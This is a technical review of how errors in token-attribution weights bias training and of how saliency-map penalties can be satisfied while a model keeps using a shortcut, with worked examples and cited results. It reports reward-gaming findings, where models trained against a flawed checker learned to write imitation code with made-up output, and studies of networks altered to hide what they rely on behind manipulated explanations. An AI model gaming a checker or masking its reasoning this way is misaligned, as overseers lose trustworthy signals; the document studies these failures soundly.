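A fault in an attribution score affects a model only through its parameter updates. This effect is easiest to analyze when a stop-gradient treats the weights as constants. Published theory covers biased gradients, faulty rewards and models that train on their own labels, but rarely attribution weights. The derivations below are therefore original unless a source is cited, and the published results serve as checks on them.

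### Influence, artifact and noise

Write the attribution score of token t as

aₜ = uₜ + dₜ + eₜ

where uₜ is the token's true influence, dₜ is the artifact and eₜ is random noise with a mean of zero. If gₜ is the gradient of the token's loss and the training weight equals the score, the update direction splits in the same way:

Σ aₜgₜ = Σ uₜgₜ + Σ dₜgₜ + Σ eₜgₜ

The first sum is the update that a perfect scorer would give. As long as the artifact keeps falling on the same kind of token, its sum points the same way at each step, so it grows in proportion to N over N steps. The noise changes sign at random, so its sum grows only as √N and shrinks as 1/√N relative to the rest of the update.

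If a response has five tokens with true influences of 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1, the middle token should get 50% of the weight. If a position artifact adds 2 to the score at each end, the scores become 3, 1, 4, 1 and 3, and the middle token's share falls to 33%. The share stays at 33% however long training runs. If there is no artifact but noise makes the share vary from step to step with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average share has a standard deviation of 1 point over 100 steps and 0.1 points over 10,000 steps.

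An artifact in the weights does lasting harm only where the tokens' losses are lowest at different parameter values and the model can't minimize them all at once. Suppose the five tokens all act on one parameter θ, each with a loss of ½(θ − cₜ)², where the target cₜ is 1 for the middle token and 0 for the others. The weighted loss is lowest at the weighted average of the targets, which is 0.5 with the true influences and 0.33 with the artifact. With noise alone, θ fluctuates around 0.5. But if all five tokens had the same target, θ would reach it under any positive weights.

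Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, prove a general version of this. They write each gradient as the true gradient ∇f plus a bias b plus zero-mean noise of variance σ², and let part of the bias scale with the true gradient: ‖b‖² ≤ m‖∇f‖² + ζ², with m below 1. For losses that rise steeply enough away from their minimum, the expected excess loss F after N steps of size γ satisfies

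F_N ≤ (1 − γμ(1 − m))^N · F₀ + (ζ² + γLσ²) / (2μ(1 − m))

where L and μ describe how sharply the loss curves. The first term fades as training goes on. In the second, the noise is multiplied by γ, so smaller steps reduce it, but no choice of step size reduces ζ². In the five-token example the bias is a constant 1/6, and the formula gives a floor of 1/72. That is exactly the excess loss at θ = 0.33. If the bias only scales with the true gradient (ζ = 0), training is slower but still reaches the minimum. On flatter losses the result can be worse than a floor: where the slope never exceeds 1, a constant bias of 2 in the wrong direction drives the parameter away forever.

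The problem also affects optimizers that adapt their step sizes. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) derives a convergence rate for two of them, Adagrad and RMSProp, with one term that shrinks with the number of steps and a bias term that remains.

For next-token prediction, much depends on whether the weight varies with the context or with the observed token. A sufficiently flexible model can match the training data separately in each context. A weight that depends only on the context, such as one that depends on position, then changes how fast the model learns there but not what it ends up learning. A weight that depends on the observed token does change the result. If word v follows a context with frequency q(v) and carries the weight w(v), the weighted loss is lowest at

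p(v) = q(v)w(v) / Σᵤ q(u)w(u)

Two equally frequent words with weights of 3 and 1 end up with probabilities of 75% and 25%.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, reach a compatible result by a different argument. They show that a constant weight w between 0 and 1 has the same effect as replacing the training target with a mixture of the observed token, with share w, and the model's own current prediction, with share 1 − w. The model's own prediction contributes no gradient, so if an artifact gives a low weight to a token that the model predicts badly, the mistake stays largely uncorrected, and the loss does not push the model toward a better alternative.

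This analysis assumes that the true influences are the right weights, which is debatable. *VCORE* (Gong, Wang et al., 2025) notes that uniform weights give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the ordinary loss, so even perfect influence weights bias that estimate. In the example, the middle token would get 20% under uniform weights and gets 33% under the flawed scores, which is between the uniform and the faithful value. Each of the two end tokens would get 12.5% under faithful weights and 20% under uniform weights, but gets 25% under the flawed scores. An artifact can thus make weights worse than faithful ones without making them worse than uniform ones.

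### How noise becomes a systematic error

The square-root rule holds only if the noise enters the weight linearly and is independent of the gradient that the weight multiplies. Common processing steps violate the first condition. Suppose a token has no influence and its score is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its average score is zero, which is correct, but its weight is always 1 after taking absolute values and averages 0.5 after clipping negative scores to zero. A noisier token then gets more weight, on average, than a less noisy one with the same influence.

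Dividing by the sum of the scores has a smaller effect of this kind. If the middle token's score in the example is 6 half the time and 2 the other half, its share is 60% half the time and 33% the other half, which averages 47% instead of the correct 50%. More training does not remove this error.

In DPO the weights sit inside the logistic function, which distorts the noise in a similar way. A pair of responses with a margin of 2 in favour of the preferred one trains with a strength of 0.12. If noise in the token weights moves the margin to 0 or 4 with equal probability, the strength is either 0.5 or 0.02, with an average of 0.26. Noise therefore more than doubles the average strength of a pair that the model already ranked correctly. Weights can also remove bias. *PORT* (2026) defines a gradient bias for preference training with wrong labels and looks for token weights that minimize it.

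Errors at different steps may also not be independent. With a frozen scorer, five passes over the same 1,000 examples repeat the same 1,000 errors instead of providing 5,000 independent ones. The errors may still average out across examples if similar tokens get unrelated errors, but extra passes don't help them average out.

The other condition, that weight and gradient are unrelated, follows from the definition of covariance:

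E[wₜgₜ] = E[wₜ] · E[gₜ] + Cov(wₜ, gₜ)

The last term does not shrink with more steps. It is nonzero, for example, if the same random batch determines both the score and the update, or if the weight depends on whether the response succeeded.

### What normalization changes

One common scheme rescales the scores of each response to a fixed spread by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The scores 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1 become −0.5, −0.5, 2, −0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying these numbers by 0.4 and adding 1 gives weights of 0.8, 0.8, 1.8, 0.8 and 0.8, which average 1.

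Usefully, the weights don't change when all the scores shrink by the same factor. Saturation could make every gradient in a response a thousand times smaller, for example, which would turn the scores into 0.001, 0.001, 0.004, 0.001 and 0.001. But the scores 1, 1, 1.003, 1 and 1 also give exactly the same weights. The difference of 0.003 might be just a rounding error, yet it affects the weights as much as a real fourfold difference in influence. Dividing these scores by their sum instead would give the middle token a weight of 20.05%, almost the same as the 20% under uniform weighting.

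Dividing by the sum causes a similar problem when all the scores are close to zero. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) analyzes this problem for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original parameters and trains only a small addition to them. One of the paper's token scores is the change in a token's log-probability since training began, which LoRA tends to keep small. Pipelines usually add a small constant to each score to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is much larger than the scores, the weights become uniform. If it is much smaller, tiny differences between the scores can concentrate the weight on a few tokens.

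The second outcome occurred in Lafuente-Mercado's experiment, which trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems. He measured concentration with the effective-token ratio, 1/(T Σ wₜ²) for T weights that sum to 1. It equals 1 for uniform weights and 1/T when a single token has all the weight. For weights based on the change in log-probability, the ratio averaged 0.055, so a 500-token response trained as if about 27 of its tokens counted. Two other scores, based on how improbable a token was and on how much it reduced the model's uncertainty, gave 0.052 and 0.073. These low ratios don't show that the credit is "spuriously sparse", as Lafuente-Mercado calls it. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so a score for improbability would be concentrated even if it worked perfectly.

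Concentrated weights also make the updates noisier. Gong and colleagues give the simplest case, in which the contributions of T tokens are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Averaging them uniformly divides the variance by T, while putting all the weight on one token does not reduce it. They correct for this by multiplying the update by a factor that restores the variance of uniform weighting. When one token has all the weight, this factor is 1/√T, or 1/20 for a response of 400 tokens. Lafuente-Mercado suggests that token weighting introduces some bias in exchange for lower variance. That seems doubtful for weights that favour improbable tokens, because he also says that such tokens often dominate the variance.

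*Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) limits how far weights can stray. It forces them to average 1, as wₜ = T · softmax(zₜ), where zₜ is the token's score, and blends them with uniform weights:

Aₜ = [(1 − λ) + λwₜ] · A

The constraint preserves the total weight but not always the scale of the gradient, although the paper concludes that it preserves that scale and only redistributes credit among tokens. If two token gradients point the same way and have lengths of 1 and 3, weights of 0.5 and 1.5 raise the length of their sum from 4 to 5. Blending limits the damage from a wrong weight, but it weakens correct differences just as much. With λ = 0.1, an artifact that doubles a token's weight from 1 to 2 raises the token's advantage by only 10%.

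### When weights bias a policy gradient

In reinforcement learning the model chooses the tokens itself, and that gives errors in the weights another route into the update. At a given point in a response, let π(v) be the probability that the model writes token v next, and A(v) the average advantage of the responses that continue with v. With a weight w(v) on each token, the expected update at that point is

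Σᵥ π(v) w(v) A(v) ∇log π(v) = Σᵥ w(v) A(v) ∇π(v)

If the product w(v)A(v) is the same for every token, the update is zero, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so their gradients sum to 0. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* uses this fact to show that subtracting a baseline from the reward adds no bias, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the token.

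A weight that depends only on the text so far can be factored out of the sum, so it changes the size of the step at that position but leaves the step's direction correct. An artifact that depends only on a token's distance from the start is therefore fairly mild.

A weight that depends on the token itself is less so. Suppose "so" and "thus" are equally likely at some point, and responses have an average advantage of 0.6 from there whichever of them comes next. The choice makes no difference, and uniform weights would leave the probabilities alone. If the weights are 0.5 and 1.5, however, the weighted advantages are 0.3 and 0.9, and the update favours "thus". In general, when the choice of token doesn't matter and the average advantage is Ā, the update equals

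Ā · ∇ Σᵥ w(v)π(v)

The model learns to write tokens that get high weights where Ā is positive and to avoid them where Ā is negative, even when the scorer is frozen.

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) finds the same structure in a different problem. In large training systems, the copy of the model that writes the responses often differs slightly from the copy that receives the updates. The paper splits the expected update into a "signal", which depends on which tokens led to reward, and a "drift", which depends only on the average reward. Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, shrinks the drift but does not remove it. A group's advantages sum to zero over whole responses, but within a response the expected advantage is positive after a promising beginning and negative after a mistake. The expected advantage is zero only at the first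 token, where all responses continue from the same prompt.

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, prove that the extra term generally remains when token-level weights are truncated or clipped probability ratios between the two copies. Both papers correct for this by subtracting the average weighted gradient over all tokens the model could have written. In principle, the same correction would work for attribution weights, but it requires a weight for every token in the vocabulary. Probability ratios are easy to compute for all of them, while an attribution score normally exists only for the token the model wrote.

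The bias is potentially largest when the weight also depends on the outcome. Suppose a token is followed by an advantage of +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so that its true average is 0. If the scorer gives it a weight of 0.5 in the successful responses and 1.5 in the others, the weighted average is

½ · (0.5 · 1) + ½ · (1.5 · (−1)) = −0.5

Training now makes the token less likely, unless every alternative at that point has the same average of −0.5, in which case the errors cancel. The weights can also reverse the sign of the average. If the token succeeds 60% of the time, its true average is +0.2, but the same weights give 0.6 · 0.5 − 0.4 · 1.5 = −0.3. Training then makes a helpful token less likely, even though every weight is positive and every reward is correct.

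An attribution weight can depend on whether the response succeeded, because pipelines usually compute the weights after the response is complete, when a token's score can reflect everything that followed it. Normalizing each response's weights to average 1 removes any difference that affects all its tokens equally, but it doesn't help if a token's share of the response's total weight depends on success.

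*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) proves that GRPO's probability ratio acts as a constant weight on each token's gradient, so an attribution weight multiplies a weight that is already there. GRPO also divides each response's loss by its length, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as a source of systematic bias. With equal negative advantages, each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty given to each token of a 100-token wrong answer. The variant Dr. GRPO drops both this division and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which reduces the bias but makes the gradients noisier.

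### Evidence from faulty rewards

Experiments with faulty rewards offer a partial test of the split into artifact and noise. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ⁻, regardless of what else is in the answer. If r is the correct reward of 0 or 1, the expected reward is

ρ⁺ + J · r, with J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Subtracting the group average removes the constant ρ⁺ and leaves the correct signal multiplied by J. With error rates of 20% in each direction, J is 0.6. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses J to analyze whether such errors only slow learning or reverse it. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies and conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, and that random errors mostly slow learning.

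*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of random and systematic errors. The study trained two language models on sums of decimal numbers and planted errors in the checker. Random errors delayed training but barely changed the final result. Systematically rejecting correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. Systematically accepting wrong answers was more harmful. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the models learned to write imitation code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. A false acceptance that occurred only half the time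 had no such effect.

But random errors are not always harmless. Gupta and Joshi cite one model, Llama-3.1-8B, that collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though J was still 0.4. In another study, flipping the rewards of only 10% of individual responses lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Errors in practice are also not usually random. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes real-world noise as "systematic and ambiguous".

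These results support the distinction between random and systematic errors, but they probably overstate the danger for token weights. A false reward can turn a penalty into a reward, while a positive weight changes only the size of a token's update within a single response, not its direction. It can reverse the average update for a token only if the weight varies with the outcome.

### The feedback loop of a live scorer

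So far the artifact has stayed the same size. A small model with two features shows when a live scorer makes an artifact worse. Let the output be θ₁ + θ₂ and the correct output 1. The two features are equally useful, and the model starts with θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.1. Each small step changes θᵢ in proportion to

wᵢ · (1 − θ₁ − θ₂)

The score of each feature is its contribution θᵢ, but an artifact adds 0.1 to the first. The initial scores are therefore 0.2 and 0.1. A frozen scorer keeps these values throughout, while a live one recomputes them at every step. Training stops when the output reaches 1, and the final values of θ₁ and θ₂ depend on how the weight follows from the score:

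| Weight proportional to | Frozen scorer: θ₁ and θ₂ | Live scorer: θ₁ and θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A constant (uniform) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| The inverse of the score | 0.37 and 0.63 | 0.46 and 0.54 |
| The square root of the score | 0.57 and 0.43 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| The score | 0.63 and 0.37 | 0.63 and 0.37 |
| The square of the score | 0.74 and 0.26 | 0.84 and 0.16 |

When the weight is proportional to the score, both scores grow by the same percentage at each step, so their ratio stays at 2 to 1 and the live scorer causes exactly as much error as the frozen one. If the weight rises more steeply than the score, the higher score grows by the larger percentage and the loop amplifies the artifact. A softmax over the raw scores also amplifies it, because the ratio of two weights then depends on the difference between the scores, which keeps widening. If the weight rises less steeply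 than the score, the lower score grows by the larger percentage and the live scorer partly corrects the error. It also partly corrects the error in schemes that give sensitive tokens less weight.

The training loss ends at zero in every row, so it can't reveal the difference. Removing the first feature from the data would reveal it, because the output would drop to 0.5 after uniform training but to 0.16 in the worst case.

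The loop requires two conditions. First, the features must share a single error, so that fitting the first feature can leave no error for the second to reduce. If each feature had its own target of 0.5, both would reach it under any positive weights, and the artifact would affect only how quickly they did. Second, a higher weight must make the model rely more on the feature whose score produced that weight. Token weights may not meet this condition, because the score describes a token as an input, while the weight trains the model to generate that token.

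Published theory on self-labelled training confirms that such loops can either correct or amplify an error. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) considers a linear classifier trained on data in which a spurious feature was correlated with the label. The classifier then trains on new, unlabelled data in which the feature is unrelated to the label, using its own predictions as labels and updating them after every step. The loss for an output s is exp(−|s|), which decreases as the classifier becomes more confident in either label.

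Training can either reduce or increase the model's reliance on the spurious feature. If the useful feature alone gives an output of 2, the loss is 0.14. If the spurious feature randomly adds or subtracts 1, the average loss rises to 0.21, so training reduces the reliance on it. But if the useful feature gives an output of 0, the same random addition lowers the loss from 1 to 0.37, so training increases the reliance.

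Chen and colleagues prove that the spurious feature's coefficient shrinks toward zero if the classifier starts out reasonably accurate, doesn't rely too much on that feature, and can separate the classes well using the useful one. A low initial loss doesn't guarantee this, because examples already classified with extreme confidence produce almost no gradient, and if most examples are like that, a few uncertain ones can push the coefficient up. The two-feature model above doesn't correct itself this way, because both its features predict the label and relying on the wrong one causes no errors. Self-correction therefore needs data in which the overrated feature causes errors.

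*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that come from the language model itself, such as its confidence or the majority vote among its answers. It shows that these rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences, which helps when its confidence matches correctness but reinforces its errors when it doesn't. Performance rose and then fell with all the methods tested, though training on small datasets avoided the collapse.

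Marek and Ryabinin make a similar distinction between fixed and moving teachers. In their account, drift toward a fixed teacher is harmless because training converges to match it. But if the teacher is a slightly distorted copy of the model that changes with each update, the error compounds. A live scorer resembles the moving teacher, but when the reward comes from an external checker, the scorer's errors can misdirect credit within a response without changing whether the response is judged correct.

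## Theory and demonstrations: when the saliency map itself is optimized

A penalty on the model's own saliency map works by changing the scores, so it can't use a stop-gradient. It relies on the assumption that a feature with low saliency scores also has little effect on the model's predictions. Small models show several ways this assumption can fail, and some of these failures also occur in experiments.

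### The Right for the Right Reasons loss

The best-known penalty of this kind comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. For each training example, a person marks the inputs that should not matter. If Aₙd is 1 when input d of example n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, the loss is

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here pₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The λ₁ term penalizes gradients at the marked inputs, and the λ₂ term keeps the parameters small. The rest is the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

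The penalty shrinks gradients at irrelevant inputs but doesn't enlarge them at relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large those should be. Ross and colleagues preferred a soft penalty to deleting the marked inputs because human marks can be imprecise. They also decided against perturbing those inputs, which requires different rules in every domain.

Their main image test, Decoy MNIST, adds a gray square to a corner of each handwritten digit. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. An ordinary network reached 55% test accuracy, compared with 96% for the same architecture on digits without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant restored the baseline accuracy. A penalty on gradients can therefore change a model's predictions as well as its saliency map.

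### What the second backward pass can see

The penalty contains the derivative of an output S with respect to the inputs. Lowering the penalty requires the derivative of that derivative with respect to the parameters, ∂²S/∂θ∂x. Each training step therefore runs one backward pass to compute the map and a second, through the operations of the first, to compute how each parameter affects the map. This technique, double backpropagation, goes back to a 1992 paper by Drucker and Le Cun.

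In a ReLU network the extra pass gives incomplete information. Take a single hidden unit:

S = v · ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

The derivative with respect to x₂ is vw₂ if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. With v = 1, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2, b = 0 and both inputs at 1, the unit receives 3, the derivative is 2, and the squared penalty is 4. The penalty's derivatives are 4 with respect to w₂ and 8 with respect to v, so a training step shrinks both. Its derivatives with respect to w₁ and b are 0, even though lowering b to −3 would switch the unit off and remove the penalty. The second pass doesn't reveal this, because the penalty stays at 4 until the unit switches off and then drops straight to 0. For the same reason, the second pass gives no information about a unit that is inactive on a training example but active on similar inputs.

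*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes the resulting discontinuities in the loss and argues that they are not a big problem in practice. *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (Joo, Jeong and colleagues) points out that a gradient penalty can train the weights of a ReLU unit because the mixed derivative with respect to input and weight is not zero. But the second derivative with respect to the input is zero, so a penalty on curvature (how fast the gradient changes with the input) needs a smoother activation function.

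In the loss of Ross and colleagues, biases do receive a signal, through the softmax. With two classes, let s be the difference between their logits and p the probability of the first class. Then

∂/∂x₂ Σₖ log pₖ = (1 − 2p) · ∂s/∂x₂

Since p depends on every parameter that affects the output, the optimizer can also lower the penalty by moving p toward 0.5, where the factor 1 − 2p is zero. This is consistent with Ross and colleagues' warning that a network trained with too large a λ₁ does no better than random guessing.

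### Ways to lower the penalty

Suppose a classifier computes s = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ describes the object and x₂ is a shortcut that someone has marked as irrelevant. In the training data, both inputs are 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. The classifier starts with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 3, so s is 4 on a positive example. If x₂ changes to −1 on that example, s becomes 1 − 3 = −2, and the prediction is wrong.

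The table compares three changes to the parameters by the size of the gradient with respect to x₂ on a positive example, for three possible outputs: s, the probability p, and the sum of log-probabilities that Ross and colleagues use.

| θ₁ and θ₂ | Training loss | Gradient of s | Gradient of p | Gradient of summed log-probabilities | s with the shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (start) | 0.018 | 3 | 0.053 | 2.9 | −2 (wrong) |
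| 4 and 0 (shortcut dropped) | 0.018 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 (right) |
| 0.1 and 0.3 (everything shrunk) | 0.51 | 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.059 | −0.2 (wrong) |
| 3 and 9 (output saturated) | 0.000006 | 9 | 0.00006 | 9 | −6 (wrong) |

Only dropping the shortcut corrects the error. Shrinking all the weights lowers two of the three gradients, but it also raises the training loss, which limits how far the weights can shrink. Saturation is more worrying if the penalty uses the gradient of p, which falls by a factor of almost 1,000. The training loss falls too, so no term in the objective counteracts the change. Saturation can't lower a penalty on the gradient of the summed log-probabilities in this way. Neither can the logit shift that Srinivas and Fleuret describe, which could bring a penalty on a single logit's gradient to zero without changing any prediction.

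None of these outputs protects against a model that is flat only at the training points. Replace the term 3x₂ with 3h(x₂), where

h(x₂) = 2 ReLU(x₂ + 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) − 1

This function is −1 below −0.5 and 1 above 0.5, and rises linearly in between. Its slope is zero at x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1, so all three gradients, and therefore the penalty, are zero on every training example. But the outputs are the same as at the start, including the wrong −2 when the shortcut is reversed.

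A model's gradient can also change without affecting its output on the data, if it changes only in directions in which the data never vary. Let x₁ and x₂ now be two pixels of the same colored square, and suppose the person marked only x₂. The pixels always have equal values, so s = 3x₂ and s = 3x₁ give the same output on every image. The squared gradient of s at the marked pixel is 9 for the first classifier and 0 for the second, although both rely entirely on the square.

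We can't detect the change from weights of 1 and 3 to weights of 4 and 0 from the training data either, because the inputs always agree there. This change is a real improvement, since the object and the shortcut can disagree in later images. Whether such a change fixes the model or just hides the problem depends on images outside the training set.

### Demonstrations that map and behavior can separate

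Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of the two-pixel example in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They assume that the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface inside a D-dimensional input space, where d is much smaller than D, and that the classifier's derivatives are bounded. Then for any target map, there is another classifier that gives exactly the same outputs on the data but has a saliency map close to the target. With scores rescaled to between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error between that map and the target is at most d/D.

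This is because the outputs on the data determine the gradient only along the d directions of the surface and don't constrain its components in the other D − d directions. For clothing images of 784 pixels, Anders and colleagues approximate the surface locally with 30 dimensions, which would put the bound at 0.04. The proof covers input gradients, gradient × input and one version of LRP. It shows that the second classifier exists, but not that a network of a given size can represent it or that training would find it.

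Anders and colleagues came close to this with real networks. They trained image classifiers to keep their outputs while their saliency maps took the shape of the number 42. The maps' structural similarity to this target was around 0.8. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 92.47% to 91.77% when they altered the input-gradient maps. Across three datasets and four saliency methods, accuracy never fell by a full percentage point.

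Their loan example shows why normalization matters. A classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. A third input, taxes paid, is always 40% of income, so large weights on income and taxes can cancel exactly. The altered classifier keeps the weight of 0.9 on gender but gives income a weight of 400.1 and taxes a weight of −1,000. Gender's share of the gradient drops from 90% to 0.06%, although its effect on decisions is the same. The loss of Ross and colleagues, which uses absolute gradients, would still penalize the gender weight in full, but a penalty on a normalized map would almost disappear.

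Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already altered the maps of three large photo classifiers. Top-1 accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the network and the alteration. In one experiment, Grad-CAM maps shifted to the border of the image for 82% to 97% of 10,000 validation images. Grad-CAM had passed the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues, so a method can pass those tests and still have its maps changed by optimization. Some alterations were much harder, and exchanging the maps of two objects in the same picture almost always failed on DenseNet121.

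They also checked whether the network's behavior had changed along with its map. When they perturbed pixels in the order of the original map's scores, the original and altered networks responded almost identically. Perturbing pixels in the altered map's order had less effect than perturbing them in random order. The altered network was evidently still using the same pixels, though they report this check for only one network and one type of alteration.

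Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, changed the images but not the network. Barely visible changes to a photo of a dog, for example, gave it the saliency map of a cat photo. This worked for six saliency methods. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001.

This happens because a ReLU network's gradient can change direction abruptly where a unit switches on or off. The function max(x₁, x₂), which equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is a simple example. Its gradient is (1, 0) at (1.001, 1) and (0, 1) at (1, 1.001), but its output is 1.001 at both points. A tiny change in the inputs thus moves the whole saliency score from one input to the other.

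### Whether ordinary penalties have the same effect

One objection is that Anders and colleagues and Heo, Joo and Moon trained their networks specifically to separate the map from the behavior. Their results prove that this separation is possible, but not that an ordinary penalty causes it. The objection applies differently to Dombrowski and colleagues, who used ordinary networks but searched for unusual images.

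The reply is sound, but an ordinary penalty can still create some pressure in the same direction. If a shortcut predicts the label, using it lowers the training loss, while the penalty only discourages a visible gradient. Dembinsky and colleagues' penalties improved maps much more than accuracy, which is consistent with this.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence. They made a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which half of each image was a decoy that revealed the label. With an ordinary gradient penalty, the median size of the gradient on the decoy was 0.0023, compared with 6.7 for a method that trained on perturbed decoys. But as a fraction of the gradient on the digit, the decoy gradient was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with perturbations. The penalty had worked largely by shrinking gradients everywhere,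 including on the digit.

They also found that flatness only at the training points can arise unintentionally. In a two-input task, a network with a gradient penalty learned a decision boundary that ignored the irrelevant input at each training point but still curved with it elsewhere. A strong penalty on the size of the parameters straightened the boundary. Their theorem for Gaussian processes, which are statistical models with adjustable smoothness, supports this. It shows that even if the derivative with respect to the irrelevant input is zero at every training point, the output still changes with that input unless the function is very smooth.

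The best recent evidence for ordinary penalties comes from Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained an image network to distinguish land birds from water birds, using photos in which the background always matched the class. They penalized attribution to a direction in the network's internal representation that encoded the background, rather than to marked pixels. They estimated this direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the attribution method, so the penalties removed most of the network's reliance on the background.

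This required updating the direction during training. With a fixed direction, accuracy still improved, but the network came to represent the background along another direction, which the penalty did not cover. This resembles the two-pixel example, although this penalty wasn't designed to cause the shift. When Fel and colleagues recomputed the direction every 50 steps, the penalty kept up with the changes, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%.

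The choice of saliency method also affected how the network satisfied the penalty. Gradient × input is a product, so it can fall to zero either because the output no longer depends on a feature or because the feature has become zero. When the penalty was applied to gradients at the last layer, the background remained visible in the representation but the output largely stopped depending on it, whereas with gradient × input the network stopped representing the background there. Training can't set input pixels to zero, so a gradient × input penalty on pixels can only make the output depend less on them.

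Ordinary penalties can therefore change a model's behavior substantially, but the penalty may fall partly because of changes that leave the shortcut in use. Better accuracy alone also doesn't show that the marked region mattered, so placebo experiments compare human-marked regions with random ones.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of a map that lies along directions in which the data vary. For the two pixels of the colored square, this turns the gradients (0, 3) and (3, 0) into the same map, (1.5, 1.5), so moving the weight from one pixel to the other no longer changes the map. In their experiments, the projected maps were considerably harder to alter, even when they trained networks specifically to alter them. Estimating the directions for CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

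They tested the projection as a way to explain models, and it seems less suitable for penalties. When an object and a shortcut always agree in the training data, projection gives a model with weights (1, 3) on the object and shortcut the same scores, (2, 2), as a model with weights (4, 0). A penalty on the projected map therefore can't reward the model for dropping the shortcut, even though this is when a penalty is most needed.

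Smoothing makes the gradient change direction less abruptly. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with the softplus function, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)), when they compute the map. They prove that the largest possible change in the normalized gradient between nearby inputs with the same output is proportional to β. With β = 1, the gradient of the max example is about (0.5, 0.5) at both points instead of jumping from one input to the other. In their experiments, values of β around 1 largely restored the original maps of the altered images. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input has a similar effect but needs 10 to 50 times as many passes. Averaging also helps against altered networks. Heo, Joo and Moon had to lose about 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy to change the averaged maps convincingly.

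Joo and colleagues train networks to have similar gradients at nearby points. They show that penalizing the distance between these gradients isn't enough, because scaling down a layer's weights lowers the distance without changing the gradients' directions or the predicted class. So they also penalize the angle between the gradients. On CIFAR-10, the similarity between a network's gradient maps with and without input noise rose from 0.72 to 0.93, while accuracy fell from 94% to 93% and training took about four times as long. Making the angle penalty too strong created a new artifact, in which the maps highlighted edges whatever the input was. Those maps were very stable, but did poorly when used to choose the pixels that supported the correct class.

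Heo, Piratla and colleagues do not use the saliency map. During training, they search for the most damaging change to the marked inputs and require the model to still predict the correct label. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, on the worst group of images.

| Training method | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
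| Damaging perturbations | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Perturbations and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The plant results probably overstate how well the perturbation method works, because the test images' backgrounds were replaced with a constant color, which is a perturbation of the marked region. The large gain on the decoy digits from combining the methods is more informative. The gradient penalty shrank the influence of both halves of the image, while perturbations preserved the influence of the digit but left a large gradient on the decoy.

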